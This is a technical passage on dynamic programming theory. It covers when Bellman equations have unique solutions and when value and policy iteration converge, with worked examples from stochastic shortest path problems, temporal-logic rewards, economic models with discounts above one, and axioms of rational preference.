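Staying for ever is optimal and has value 0. The only proper policy exits and has value −1. Every number from −1 upwards solves v = T v, including both of these values. Value iteration stays at any initial guess of −1 or more, and moves from any lower guess to −1 in one application of T. It therefore returns the optimal value only if it starts at 0. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis exclude this case by requiring every improper policy to have value minus infinity from some state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) drops that requirement and uses this example to show what can go wrong.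 The table compares four versions of the problem.

| Reward for staying | Reward for exiting | Solutions of v = T v | Optimal value | Best proper value | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | reaches −1 from every guess |
| 0 | −1 | all v ≥ −1 | 0 | −1 | reaches −1 from lower guesses, stays at all others |
| 0 | 1 | all v ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | reaches 1 from lower guesses, stays at all others |
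| 0.1 | −1 | none | infinity | −1 | eventually grows by 0.1 per application |

In the last row c is negative, so staying for ever earns an infinite total. Bertsekas and Yu show that the Bellman equation has no finite solution when a proper policy exists and some optimal value is infinite. If v were a solution with v ≥ −b for some constant b, then v = T^k v ≥ T^k 0 − b for every k. Since T^k 0 is at least what any policy earns in k steps, v + b would be a finite upper bound on every policy's value, contradicting the infinite optimal value.

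Policy iteration is also unreliable when staying has zero reward and no discounting. If it starts from the exit policy in the second version, it values both staying and exiting at −1, so it may stop there and miss the optimal value of 0. In the third version, it may alternate between the two policies, because staying ties with exiting when the current policy is to exit.

In larger problems, value iteration can return values that no stationary policy has. Suppose left moves in White's three-state chain have reward 0, while right moves still have reward −1. An agent that always goes left gets a total reward of 0, so the optimal values are (0, 0, 0). The best proper policy always goes right and has values (−3, −2, −1). Starting from −2.5 in every state, value iteration stops at (−2.5, −2, −1). No stationary policy has value −2.5 in s1, because it either stays there forever with total reward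 0 or has an expected total reward of at most −3.

### Two repairs with different answers

A common fix is to discount every step by a factor γ slightly below one. In the one-state problem with c = 0, the operator becomes T v = max{γv, −1}. Its only fixed point is 0, so the agent stays for ever.

Another repair is to subtract a small amount δ from the reward at every step before the end. The operator is then T v = max{v − δ, −1 − δ}, whose only fixed point is −1 − δ. The agent exits, and the value tends to −1 as δ tends to zero. In the chain with free left moves, the discount likewise gives (0, 0, 0), while the penalty gives (−3, −2, −1) in the limit.

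If no reward is positive, the optimal discounted value always tends to the optimal undiscounted value v∗ as γ tends to one. For a fixed policy, raising γ lowers the discounted value towards the undiscounted one. Since there are finitely many stationary policies, one of them is optimal along some sequence of discounts tending to one. Its undiscounted value cannot exceed v∗, but along that sequence its discounted value is at least that of the policy that attains v∗, so the limit is v∗.

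The charge selects v̂(s), the best value that a proper policy can achieve. Bertsekas and Yu prove this whenever v∗ is finite and a proper policy exists, even if rewards have both signs. The charge lowers the value of a proper policy with N expected steps by only δN. An improper policy has a closed set of undiscounted states, where its average reward is at most zero because v∗ is finite. The charge makes this average negative, so the policy's value there is minus infinity. The Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis theorem then applies to the charged problem.

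A charge that is too large can select the wrong proper policy. Suppose the agent can finish in one step for −1 or in 200 steps for a total of −0.9. With δ = 0.001, the charged values are −1.001 and −1.1, so the agent takes the short route, which is 0.1 worse than the long one. It takes the long route if δ is below 0.1/199, or about 0.0005. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) states that a policy within ε of the optimum for the charged problem is also within ε of the best proper value, but this example contradicts that claim. The proof lets δ tend to zero while holding the policy fixed, although the policy depends on δ. The correct bound is ε plus δ times the expected number of steps under the best proper policy.

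Bertsekas and Yu also use the charge to repair policy iteration. Their version starts from a proper policy and includes the charge when calculating each policy's value. It reduces the charge towards zero from round to round. Every policy it produces is proper, and their values converge to v̂.

### The smallest and largest solutions

Bertsekas and Yu show that v̂ solves the Bellman equation and that value iteration converges to it from every starting guess v ≤ v̂. The solution of the charged problem satisfies v_δ = T v_δ − δ, and letting δ tend to zero gives v̂ = T v̂. Convergence follows from the earlier argument for guesses below the optimum, with the optimal policy replaced by a proper policy that attains v̂.

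It follows that v̂ is the smallest finite solution. If u is any other solution and value iteration starts from the smaller of u and v̂ in each state, the iterates converge to v̂ but never rise above u, so v̂ ≤ u. Bertsekas's work on affine monotonic models has a corresponding result for nonpositive rewards, with contractive policies in place of proper ones.

Value iteration can find v̂ by starting from the value of any proper policy, or from anything lower. Finding v∗ is harder when the two differ. If no reward is positive, v∗ is the largest solution that is nowhere positive. Bertsekas combines two older results on which starting guesses lead value iteration to v∗. If each state has finitely many actions, any guess between v∗ and zero works. Any guess between c v∗ and v∗ also works, for any constant c ≥ 1.

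These conditions simplify when there are finitely many states. Value iteration converges to v∗ from any guess that is nowhere positive and is zero wherever v∗ is zero, because some multiple c v∗ lies below the guess. If v∗ is negative in every state and a proper policy exists, then c v∗ also lies below v̂ for a large enough c. Value iteration from c v∗ then converges to both v∗ and v̂, so they are equal. With nonpositive rewards, the optimal and best proper values can therefore differ only if the agent can avoid all further negative rewards from some state.

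Bertsekas and Yu use this fact to change the problem so that v∗ is the only solution. They merge every state where v∗ = 0 with the final state, and value iteration on the merged problem then converges to v∗ from every starting guess. A search similar to the one for undiscounted cycles finds these states. It starts with all states and repeatedly removes any state where every action either has nonzero reward or could lead to a removed state. The states that remain are those where v∗ = 0.

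The two values also agree if v∗ is finite and v̂ is nowhere negative, whatever the signs of the rewards. Then v̂ = T^k v̂ ≥ T^k 0, and T^k 0 is at least what any policy earns in k steps, so v̂ ≥ v∗. Bertsekas and Yu give the example of searching several sites for a valuable object. Searching is costly, but the searcher can stop at any time without penalty, so stopping at once is a proper policy that loses nothing.

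When rewards can be positive or negative and transitions are random, v∗ may not solve the Bellman equation. For example, suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, and B gives a reward of −1 and leads back to A. The agent can also exit from A with a reward of −10. A start state gives no reward and leads to A or B with equal probability. If the agent never exits, the total from A alternates between 1 and 0, and the total from B alternates between −1 and 0. Bertsekas and Yu define the value as the lower limit of these totals, so A has value 0 and B has value −1. The expected total from the start state is always 0 because the two cases cancel, but the Bellman equation requires the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5. With a discount slightly below one, the values of A, B and the start state are instead near 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and their limits as the discount approaches one do solve the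 equation.

### Infinite state spaces

Bertsekas extends the results to arbitrary sets of states and actions when no reward is positive. A policy is now proper at a state if its expected cost and expected number of steps from that state are both finite. The best proper value v̂ still solves the Bellman equation. But value iteration is only sure to converge to v̂ from a guess v ≤ v̂ if, under every policy that is proper at the starting state, the expected value of v at the state reached after k steps tends to zero as k grows.

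Bounded guesses always meet this condition, but unbounded guesses may not. In one of Bertsekas's examples, the state is a number x. With probability 0.9 the process moves to x/0.9, and otherwise it ends. There are no rewards or choices, so the true value is zero everywhere. But v(x) = −|x| also solves the Bellman equation, because 0.9 × |x/0.9| = |x|. The size of the guess grows as fast as the chance of still running falls, so the guess's expected value never shrinks towards zero. If we treat the chance of continuing as a discount, the example shows that even a constant discount of 0.9 allows extra solutions when guesses are unbounded.

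Bertsekas obtains a simpler result when rewards are bounded and some policy's expected duration stays within a single limit from every state where v̂ is finite. Among solutions that are nowhere positive and are bounded on those states, v∗ is the largest and v̂ is the smallest. Value iteration converges to v̂ from any starting guess that is bounded on those states and nowhere above v̂.

Bertsekas's book chapter *Noncontractive Models* reports that a deterministic problem can have zero, finitely many, or infinitely many solutions between v̂ and v∗. It also notes that merging the states where v∗ = 0 is safe only in finite problems. With infinitely many states, v̂ and v∗ can differ even if every state has a strictly negative optimal value.

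### Unavoidable dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach its goal. If every policy risks entering one, no policy is proper. Bertsekas sets v̂ to minus infinity at states where no policy is proper, which keeps the theory consistent but doesn't rank the policies. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge for a reward of −1, with a 10% chance of falling into a pit, or take a road for a reward of −20, with a 1% chance of falling in. If every step in the pit gives a reward of −1 for ever, both routes have value minus infinity.

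One way to make the values finite is to let the agent give up in any state for a fixed penalty D. Bertsekas and Yu suggest adding an artificial exit with a large penalty to find a safe starting guess. The exit also handles dead ends. Giving up everywhere is a proper policy, and if every other step has a strictly negative reward, every improper policy has value minus infinity from some state. The Bellman equation then has a unique solution. In the example, the bridge has value −1 − 0.1D and the road has value −20 − 0.01D, so the road is better if D exceeds about 211. If D is below about 1.1, the robot gives up without trying either route.

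A constant discount also makes the pit's cost finite, but the designer sets that penalty indirectly, through γ. If each route takes one step, entering the pit has a discounted cost of γ/(1 − γ), and the robot takes the road only if γ exceeds about 0.9953. If the pit had no running cost, its discounted cost would be zero, the same as the goal's, and the robot would take the bridge however risky it was.

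A third approach is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, using a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. The robot then takes the road, and costs can break ties. But in the pit the Bellman equation reduces to v = v, which any number solves, so the values of dead-end states must be fixed at zero.

### Temporal-logic tasks

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for tasks such as "keep returning to the charging point and never enter the stairwell". A standard construction translates such a task into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress. Combining the automaton's state with the environment's state gives a larger decision process, in which some states are "accepting". A path satisfies the task if and only if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

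Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, study a widely used reward that turns the probability of success into a value. Bozkurt and others introduced it in 2020. When the current state is accepting, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount is γ_B. Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the discount is γ, with γ_B < γ ≤ 1.

If γ = 1, a path that visits accepting states infinitely often has return

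(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

A path that visits them only m times fails the task but still has a return of 1 − γ_B^m, which is about 0.39 for γ_B = 0.99 and 50 visits. A policy's value is therefore at least its probability of success, and approaches that probability as γ_B tends to one.

Setting γ below 1 can greatly reduce the value of a successful path. Suppose a path visits an accepting state every 100 steps, with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Its return is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹⁹), or about 0.097, even though the path satisfies the task. Setting γ = 1 raises the return to 1. Xuan and colleagues list four papers from 2021 to 2023 that allow γ = 1.

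With γ = 1, however, the Bellman equation can have several solutions. In an example by Xuan and colleagues, the agent chooses in s1 between moving to s2 and moving to s3, and then stays where it is for ever. Only s2 is accepting. The equations for the two final states are

v(s2) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B v(s2) and v(s3) = v(s3).

The first gives v(s2) = 1, but v(s3) can be any number. If a program starts with a value of 2 in every state, v(s2) falls towards 1 while v(s3) stays at 2, so the program moves to s3 and fails the task.

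For a fixed policy, the problem comes from "rejecting bottom components", which are closed sets of mutually reachable states with no accepting state. Such a set has no discounting and no reward, so any constant value satisfies the Bellman equation inside it. A wrong constant also causes errors in the values of states that lead to the set. If a policy enters the set with probability 0.3 without visiting an accepting state first, a wrong value of 2 inside the set adds 0.6 to the starting state's value.

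Xuan and colleagues prove that the policy's value is the only solution that equals zero on every rejecting bottom component. The graph test for a fixed policy also shows this. Once those values are zero, we can treat the components as the final state, and every closed set among the remaining states contains an accepting state, where the discount is below one. Using a discount γ slightly below one on the rejecting components would also make zero the only solution there, while a penalty at each step would make the value minus infinity.

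Fixing the values directly requires knowing which states belong to rejecting components, but starting from zero does not. A rejecting component has no rewards, so its values stay at zero throughout. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, use this to prove that repeated application of the policy operator converges to the policy's value. Let n' be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components, and let ε be the smallest positive transition probability. After k applications with γ = 1, the error is at most

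(1 − (1 − γ_B) ε^{n'})^{⌊k/(n'+1)⌋}

times its initial size, in the maximum norm.

The proof shows a multi-step contraction. From any of the n' states, the process has a probability of at least ε^{n'} of leaving that group within n' steps. It then enters either an accepting state, where the next step has discount γ_B, or a rejecting component, where the error is zero. Every n' + 1 applications of the Bellman operator therefore shrink the largest error by at least the factor in the bound.

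Xuan and Wang test the bound on three states where c leads to b, b leads to a, and a leads back to b. Only a is accepting, and γ_B is 0.99. The bound guarantees that the error shrinks by a factor of 0.99 every three applications. The actual error shrinks by that factor once in the first three applications and then once every two. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 919 applications, and the bound guarantees it within 1,377. The expected discounted numbers of steps from a, b and c are 199, 200 and 201, so the weighted norm from the earlier sections has a contraction factor of 200/201, which guarantees the same reduction within 926 applications.

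With random transitions, the bound by Xuan and Wang can be far too loose to use. If ε = 0.1 and n' = 10, it guarantees only that the error shrinks by one part in a trillion every 11 applications of the operator.

Xuan and Wang leave value iteration and Q-learning to future work, because a change of policy can create new rejecting components. The results on smallest solutions cover value iteration on a known model. We can merge every state from which the agent cannot reach an accepting state with the final state. A proper policy then exists, because the agent can always head for an accepting state, and each visit to one ends the process with probability 1 − γ_B. No reward is negative, so v̂ is nonnegative and equals v∗. Value iteration therefore converges to v∗ from any guess at or below v∗. In practice, the merging is unnecessary if value iteration starts from zero, because the values of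 the states that would be merged stay at zero.

An agent that knows the exact optimal values can still fail by choosing a maximising action. Suppose that in some state the agent can either wait without discounting or move to an accepting state of value 1. Both actions are worth 1, but an agent that always waits never satisfies the task. A program can avoid this by working backwards from the accepting and merged states. In each remaining state, it picks a maximising action that has some chance of leading to a state it has already processed. The resulting policy is proper, so its value is v∗.

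## Can a discount exceed one without making values infinite?

Values can stay finite when some discounts exceed one, provided the high discounts do not last too long. The four equivalent conditions for a fixed policy restrict the expected product of many discounts, but not any single discount. A discount of 1.02 cannot be a probability of continuing, so the link to stochastic shortest path problems no longer holds. The graph tests do not apply either, because they assume that no discount exceeds one.

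### Why economists use such discounts

In economic models the discount usually measures patience, and many models let patience differ between people or change over time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites Krusell and Smith, who gave households different discounts to match the concentration of wealth. Patient households accumulate more. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, by John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang, lists models in which changes in patience help explain share prices and swings in total consumption.

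Discounts above one come mostly from research on the zero lower bound, the level below which a central bank cannot easily cut its interest rate. A household with steady consumption and discount β has no reason to save more or less when the real interest rate r satisfies β(1 + r) = 1. This rate is about 1% per period when β is 0.99 and about −2% when β is 1.02. If households temporarily become patient enough to push β above one, the rate that balances saving and borrowing falls below zero, and the central bank cannot easily cut its own rate to match. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo used a shock of this kind to study how much government spending raises output when the interest rate is stuck at zero.

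Discounts that vary with the delay before a reward can make a plan that is optimal today look wrong tomorrow, even without new information, as Strotz showed in work that *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* also cites. Discounts that vary with the state do not cause this problem, because the return keeps its recursive form. Whatever state comes next, the best plan from there is the continuation of today's best plan.

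### A theorem for discounts set from outside

As with Perov's principle, Stachurski and Zhang split the state into a part x that the agent controls and an outside Markov process z. The discount is β(z). Their theorem has three assumptions:

1. Rewards are bounded and continuous, and the agent's available choices form a compact set that varies continuously with the state.
2. The discount is nonnegative, bounded and continuous, and expectations about the next z vary continuously with the current z.
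3. Eventual discounting holds, so for some n the expected product of n discounts is below one from every starting z.

The first two hold whenever there are finitely many states and actions. If all three hold, v∗ is finite and is the only bounded continuous solution of the Bellman equation. An optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks maximising actions for v∗. Value iteration converges to v∗ from any bounded continuous initial guess, and the values that policy iteration produces also converge to v∗.

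The proof bounds the gap between two guesses whose largest difference is D. After one application of T, the gap at (x,z) is at most β(z)D. After n applications, it is at most D times the expected product of the first n discounts. The agent's choices again don't affect this bound, because they change only x. T^n is therefore a contraction if the expected product of the first n discounts is below one for every starting z.

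A single application of the Bellman operator cannot be a contraction in the maximum norm if β(z) exceeds one for some z. If one guess is higher than another by 1 in every state, the gap becomes β(z) after one application, so it widens wherever β(z) > 1.

Stachurski and Zhang assume that the agent knows the current discount when it acts. They show that the theorem also holds if the agent learns the discount only at the end of the period, as with a transition-based discount.

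### A temporary discount of 1.02

In the model of Christiano and his co-authors, the discount starts at 1.02. Each period it stays there with probability p; otherwise it drops permanently to β_low, which is below one. With the high state first, the discounted transition matrix has rows (1.02p, 1.02(1 − p)) and (0, β_low). Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so ρ is the larger of 1.02p and β_low. As Stachurski and Zhang point out, eventual discounting holds exactly when 1.02p < 1, which means p must be below about 0.980. Christiano and his co-authors consider values of p up to 0.82, so 1.02p is at most about 0.836.

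The product of discounts grows by 2% in each period spent in the high state, but the probability of still being there is multiplied by p each period. The second effect outweighs the first when 1.02p < 1.

To see how long this takes, let p = 0.82 and β_low = 0.99. Starting from the high state, the expected product of the first k discounts is

1.195 × 0.99^k − 0.195 × 0.836^k.

The expected product of discount factors, maximized over starting states, rises to 1.058 after six periods and first falls below one after 17. T must therefore be applied 17 times before the combined operator is a contraction in the maximum norm. But if the norm gives the high state 1.195 times the weight of the low state, a single application of T is a contraction with factor 0.99.

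The next table shows the value of receiving 1 in every period, starting from the high state. From the low state this value is always 100.

| p | 1.02p | Expected periods at 1.02 | Value from the high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.836 | 5.6 | 118 |
| 0.90 | 0.918 | 10 | 137 |
| 0.97 | 0.989 | 33 | 383 |
| 0.98 | 0.9996 | 50 | 7,600 |
| 0.99 | 1.0098 | 100 | infinite |

The failure in the last row is easy to miss if a program solves the linear equations v = r + P_γ v directly. At p = 0.99, this gives −206 for the high state, which is finite but has the wrong sign, while iteration from zero grows without limit. In finite models with strictly positive rewards, a negative value is a reliable warning. If ρ > 1, any solution is negative in at least one state, because a positive solution would require ρ < 1.

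### Persistence and volatility

Stachurski and Zhang also calculate ρ for three published models in which the discount fluctuates around a mean. One is the household-saving model by Hubmer, Krusell and Smith mentioned earlier. The other two, by Nakata and later by Hills, Nakata and Schmidt, are models of monetary policy near the zero lower bound. In each model, the discount's deviation from its mean is φ times the previous deviation plus a random shock, so φ measures how persistent the deviations are.

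| Model | Mean discount | φ | Standard deviation of shocks | Periods with discount above one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubmer and colleagues | 0.944 | 0.992 | 0.0006 | almost none | 0.9469 |
| Nakata | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.0039 | 25% | 0.9953 |
| Hills and colleagues | 0.99875 | 0.85 | 0.0062 | 46% | 0.9996 |

The percentages follow from the normal distribution of the discount, before the modellers replace the process with a finite grid. In the model of Hills and colleagues, the discount exceeds one almost half the time, and values are still finite, but only by a small margin. A payoff of 1 per period would be worth 2,500 at a constant discount of 0.9996 and 800 at a constant discount equal to the mean.

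A model for the logarithm of the discount gives an exact formula. Suppose the log discount has mean μ, persistence φ and normally distributed shocks with standard deviation σ. A shock of size ε changes the current log discount by ε, the next by φε, the one after by φ²ε, and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − φ). Over a long stretch of k periods, the sum of the log discounts is therefore normal with mean close to kμ and variance close to kσ²/(1 − φ)². The expected value of the exponential of a normal variable is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance. Taking the k-th root gives the long-run growth rate

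exp(μ + σ²/(2(1 − φ)²)).

Stachurski and Zhang find that this rate is very close to the spectral radius of a discretised version. With μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.02, raising φ from 0.92 to 0.94 moves the rate from 0.981 to 1.006, so eventual discounting fails. The rate passes one at φ of about 0.937. It rises because high discounts last longer, while the average discount in a single period hardly changes, from 0.952 to 0.953.

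The formula also shows why persistence and volatility reinforce each other. Doubling σ quadruples the second term in the exponent, and raising φ from 0 to 0.94 multiplies that term by 278. A coarse grid can understate the spectral radius enough to hide a borderline failure. At φ = 0.94, the spectral radius is 1.001 with 10 grid points and 1.005 with 200, compared with 1.006 from the formula.

Large discounts matter less if later discounts must offset them. In some models of the business cycle, the product of the first k discounts is b^k Z_k, where Z is an outside shock that starts at 1 and stays between two positive bounds. Each discount is then b times the ratio of the new Z to the old one. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting holds exactly when b < 1, however much Z fluctuates. For example, let b be 0.99 and Z be 1 or 2 with equal chance each period. When Z is 1, the next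 discount is 0.99 or 1.98, with a mean of 1.485. But the product of k discounts is never more than 2 × 0.99^k, and ρ is 0.99.

### Expected products and typical paths

Eventual discounting concerns the expected product of discounts, which can behave differently from the product along a typical path. Suppose each discount is 2 or 0.1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and every reward is 1. Over a long path, about half the discounts are 2 and half are 0.1, so each step multiplies the product by about √(2 × 0.1), or 0.447, on average. By the law of large numbers, the product tends to zero along almost every path, fast enough that the return is finite.

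The mean discount is (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05. Because the discounts are independent, the expected product of k of them is 1.05^k, and the expected return is

1 + 1.05 + 1.05² + … = ∞.

The same conclusion follows from White's result that only the average discount for each transition enters the value equations. The policy operator is T v = 1 + 1.05v, as if the discount were always 1.05.

Rare paths account for the difference. After 20 steps the median product is about 10⁻⁷, while the mean is 2.65. About 93% of that mean comes from the roughly one path in 5,000 on which 0.1 occurs at most twice. A simulation of 1,000 paths has an 82% chance of containing no such path, so its average would usually make the discounting look strong.

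The model with a temporary discount of 1.02 behaves the same way at p = 0.99. The process leaves the high state with probability one, and every discount after that is 0.99, so almost every path has a finite return. The mean return is infinite because a stay of k periods in the high state multiplies later rewards by 1.02^k, and long stays are not rare enough to offset this growth.

The μ term in the log formula describes a typical path, along which the cumulative discount factor is multiplied by exp(μ) per step, or 0.951 when μ = −0.05, regardless of the persistence φ. The other term, σ²/(2(1 − φ)²), comes from paths with unusually long runs of high discount factors.

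If ρ(P_γ) < 1, the expected products of discounts have a finite sum, so the product tends to zero along almost every path. The coin example shows that the converse is false. Even when ρ(P_γ) < 1, sampled returns can have infinite variance, which matters for learning from samples.

### When the condition is necessary

If an outside process sets the discounts, eventual discounting is necessary for value iteration to converge to the same limit from every guess, whatever the rewards. Raising a guess by 1 in every state raises the result of k applications of T by the expected product of k discounts. If eventual discounting fails, the largest expected product across starting states is at least 1 for every k, so the iterates from the two guesses always differ by at least 1 in some state and cannot converge to the same limit.

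Whether values are finite also depends on the rewards. Stachurski and Zhang show that if every reward lies between two positive bounds, the expected return is finite exactly when ρ < 1. When ρ ≥ 1, they take a positive function e, scaled to be at most one, that the discount operator multiplies by ρ. The expected product of k discounts starting from state z is then at least ρ^k e(z), so the sum over k diverges.

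They state the result for every starting state, but that requires e to be positive everywhere. In the temporary-discount model with p = 0.99, e is zero in the low state, and the value from there is still 100. If the outside process has finitely many states and can reach each state from every other with positive discounts along the way, the value is infinite from every state.

With rewards of both signs, values can be finite even when ρ exceeds one. Suppose each discount is 2 or 0.1 as before, but each reward is 1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of everything else. The value is defined as the sum of expected discounted rewards, and each of these is zero, so the value is zero. The policy operator is T v = 1.05v. Its only fixed point is zero, but iterating from any other guess moves away from zero.

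For some preferences, only sufficiency is known. Economists often use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness ψ to shift consumption between periods. The Bellman operator is then not a contraction under the usual distances, even after several steps. For ψ > 1 and risk aversion above one, Stachurski and Zhang prove that an optimal policy exists if eventual discounting holds with β replaced by

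β^{1/(1 − 1/ψ)} R,

where R is the gross return on savings.

Stachurski and Zhang test this condition on a model of share prices by Albuquerque and colleagues, with ψ = 1.4567. The exponent is about 3.2, persistence is 0.991, and the shocks to the log discount have a standard deviation of only 0.0006. If R is fixed at 1, the long-run rate is 1.0168. With the model's own returns, Stachurski and Zhang simulate 100,000 paths and estimate a rate of 1.0036 over 100 periods and 1.0132 over 1,000. The condition fails, but they have not shown that it is necessary here, so the problem may still have a solution. Albuquerque and colleagues assume that a solution exists and do not solve the household's problem directly.

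### When rewards grow

Growth in rewards can create an effective discount above one even when the actual discount is constant and below one. For example, suppose a saver discounts each period by β, earns a gross return R on savings, and gets a reward of c^θ from consuming c, with θ between zero and one. Multiplying wealth by R multiplies every achievable reward by R^θ, so if we divide values by wealth^θ, the effective discount is at most βR^θ. With β = 0.96 and R = 1.05, this bound is 0.984 for θ = 0.5 but 1.008 for θ = 1. At θ = 1 the optimal value is infinite, because saving everything for one more period always raises the discounted payoff by 0.8%.

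When the discount and the return both depend on an outside state, the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by βR^θ replaces P_γ. Stachurski and Zhang show that if this matrix has a spectral radius below one, v∗ is finite and value iteration converges from any guess that scales with wealth as the reward does. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) uses a similar matrix, which also averages over independent shocks, and describes the condition as discounting that outpaces the growth of returns in the long run. Setting θ = 0 removes the returns from the matrix, so the condition then depends only on the discounts and the transition probabilities.

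*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* solves a saving problem with general concave utility by iterating on marginal utility, the gain from consuming slightly more. The matrix then contains βR, as if θ were one. The example with θ = 0.5 would fail the resulting condition, although its value is finite.

### When actions affect the discount

Stachurski and Zhang leave open what happens when the agent's choices affect the discount. Yeh addresses this case by requiring the growth rate of the worst-policy operator M to be below one, which still allows individual discounts to exceed one.

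One application builds on Becker and Mulligan's suggestion that people can invest in becoming more patient. Yeh considers a discount Z_t b(k_t), where Z_t is an outside process and b rises with the agent's capital k_t but never exceeds one. The discount can exceed one when Z_t does. Checking eventual discounting for Z_t is enough, as in the earlier example of a household that becomes less patient as it consumes more.

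Yeh also shows when the condition is necessary for a fixed policy. The state space must be compact, rewards must be strictly positive, and every part of the state space must eventually be reachable from every other under the policy. Under further continuity and concavity assumptions, a continuous policy has a positive, bounded and continuous value exactly when its spectral radius is below one. In that case, the policy operator is a contraction in a norm weighted by the corresponding eigenvector, with a contraction factor equal to the spectral radius.

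For the Bellman operator, Yeh concludes that if M has a growth rate of one or more, value iteration does not converge and the Bellman equation has no solution. The theorem behind this assumes positive rewards, and the conclusion can fail without them. Suppose the agent in the temporary-discount model can choose between p = 0.82 and p = 0.99 while the discount is 1.02. M then has a growth rate of 1.0098. With a reward of 1 per period, always choosing p = 0.99 has infinite value, and the Bellman equation has no solution.

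With a reward of −1 per period, the agent does best to choose p = 0.82, and the optimal values are −118 in the high state and −100 in the low state. These solve the Bellman equation, but so do 206 and −100. If the guess for the high state is 206, p = 0.99 looks better because it keeps the agent longer in a state that appears valuable, and the discount above one keeps the guess at 206. Value iteration converges to the optimal values from any guess that is zero or negative in both states. If it starts at 300 in the high state and −100 in the low state, the high state's value grows without limit.

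This example meets the conditions that guaranteed a unique solution for stochastic shortest path problems, because one policy is contractive and the other has value minus infinity from the high state. But the earlier proof also relied on P_γ^k v staying bounded, which it does when no discount exceeds one. Here P_γ^k v can grow fast enough to offset the accumulated losses, so the false value of 206 remains a solution.

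## Do axioms of rational preference guarantee convergence?

The results so far take the rewards and discounts as given. Decision theorists have tried to derive both from axioms, which are conditions that an agent's preferences must meet to count as rational. The usual axioms lead to a Bellman equation whose discount can vary, but they put no upper limit on that discount. Convergence requires a further assumption about the distant future, which is less clearly a requirement of rationality.

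### From preferences to a recursion

The derivation starts from the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which applies to an agent that ranks lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem assumes that the ranking covers every pair of lotteries and contains no cycles. It also assumes that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change their order, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so U and α + βU represent the same preferences for any β > 0.

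Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the theorem to "prospects", which are pairs of a state s and a policy Π that may change over time. Pitis also assumed dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent about to take action a ranks the plans for what follows the same way it will after taking a.

Fix s and a, and write aΠ for taking a and then following Π. Before the action, this plan has utility U(s,aΠ). After the action, it has the average of U(s',Π) over next states. By dynamic consistency, the two functions rank all plans alike, and this includes mixtures of plans. If a third plan is as good as an even mixture of two others before the action, it is also as good as that mixture afterwards, so its utility lies halfway between theirs on both scales. The two scales can therefore differ only in their zero and unit, which gives

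U(s,aΠ) = r(s,a) + γ(s,a) Σ P(s'|s,a) U(s',Π), with γ(s,a) > 0.

The multiplier γ(s,a) converts utility differences after the action into differences before it. The derivation requires γ(s,a) to be positive but doesn't require it to be below one.

Pitis presents the result as justifying a slight generalisation of White's discounting, but the result also excludes some of White's cases, because a discount of zero breaks dynamic consistency. In the three-state chain, completing the task returns the agent to s1 with discount zero, so the agent has no preference about how the next attempt goes until it has completed the current one. A separate final state avoids this conflict.

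Discounts that depend on the next state can also break dynamic consistency. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state x, with discount 1, or state y, with discount 0.5. Before the action, a plan worth 2 at x and 0 at y has an expected discounted value of 1, while a plan worth 0 at x and 3 at y has an expected discounted value of 0.75. After the action, the averages are 1 and 1.5, so the order reverses. Adding a state for each transition and applying the discount on leaving that state restores consistency.

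### A plan with a utility but no finite value

Suppose that in a single state the agent can hold or exit. Holding has reward −1 and multiplier 2, while exiting has reward 0 and ends the process. If the agent holds k times and then exits, its utility is

−1 − 2 − 4 − … − 2^{k−1} = 1 − 2^k.

The utility of holding for ever must satisfy U = −1 + 2U, so it is 1. With this value, every deterministic plan satisfies the recursion, and the preferences satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency. But these preferences rank holding for ever (utility 1) above exiting at once (utility 0), even though each extra period of holding before an exit makes the agent worse off. The discounted rewards from holding for ever sum to minus infinity, and the policy has spectral radius 2.

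The example includes only deterministic plans, as does a later version of the axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026). The 2019 axioms also cover random plans, which rule out the example. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to hold, the recursion becomes U = U − 0.5, which has no solution. But random plans don't rule out every noncontractive policy. In the earlier one-state problem where staying gives zero reward, staying forever can have any utility.

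### The axiom that gives long-run discounting

Pitis's last axiom, horizon continuity, excludes the hold-or-exit example. It requires U(s,Π_kΩ) to converge to U(s,Π) as k grows, where Π_kΩ is the plan that follows Π for k steps and then switches to Ω. In the example, if Π holds forever and Ω exits, U(s,Π_kΩ) = 1 − 2^k, which falls without limit instead of converging to U(s,Π) = 1.

To connect the axiom to the spectral radius, let π be a stationary policy with discounted transition matrix P_γ. Write u(Π) for the vector of utilities of Π from each state. Applying the recursion k times to π_kΩ and to π, and subtracting, gives

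u(π_kΩ) − u(π) = P_γ^k (u(Ω) − u(π)).

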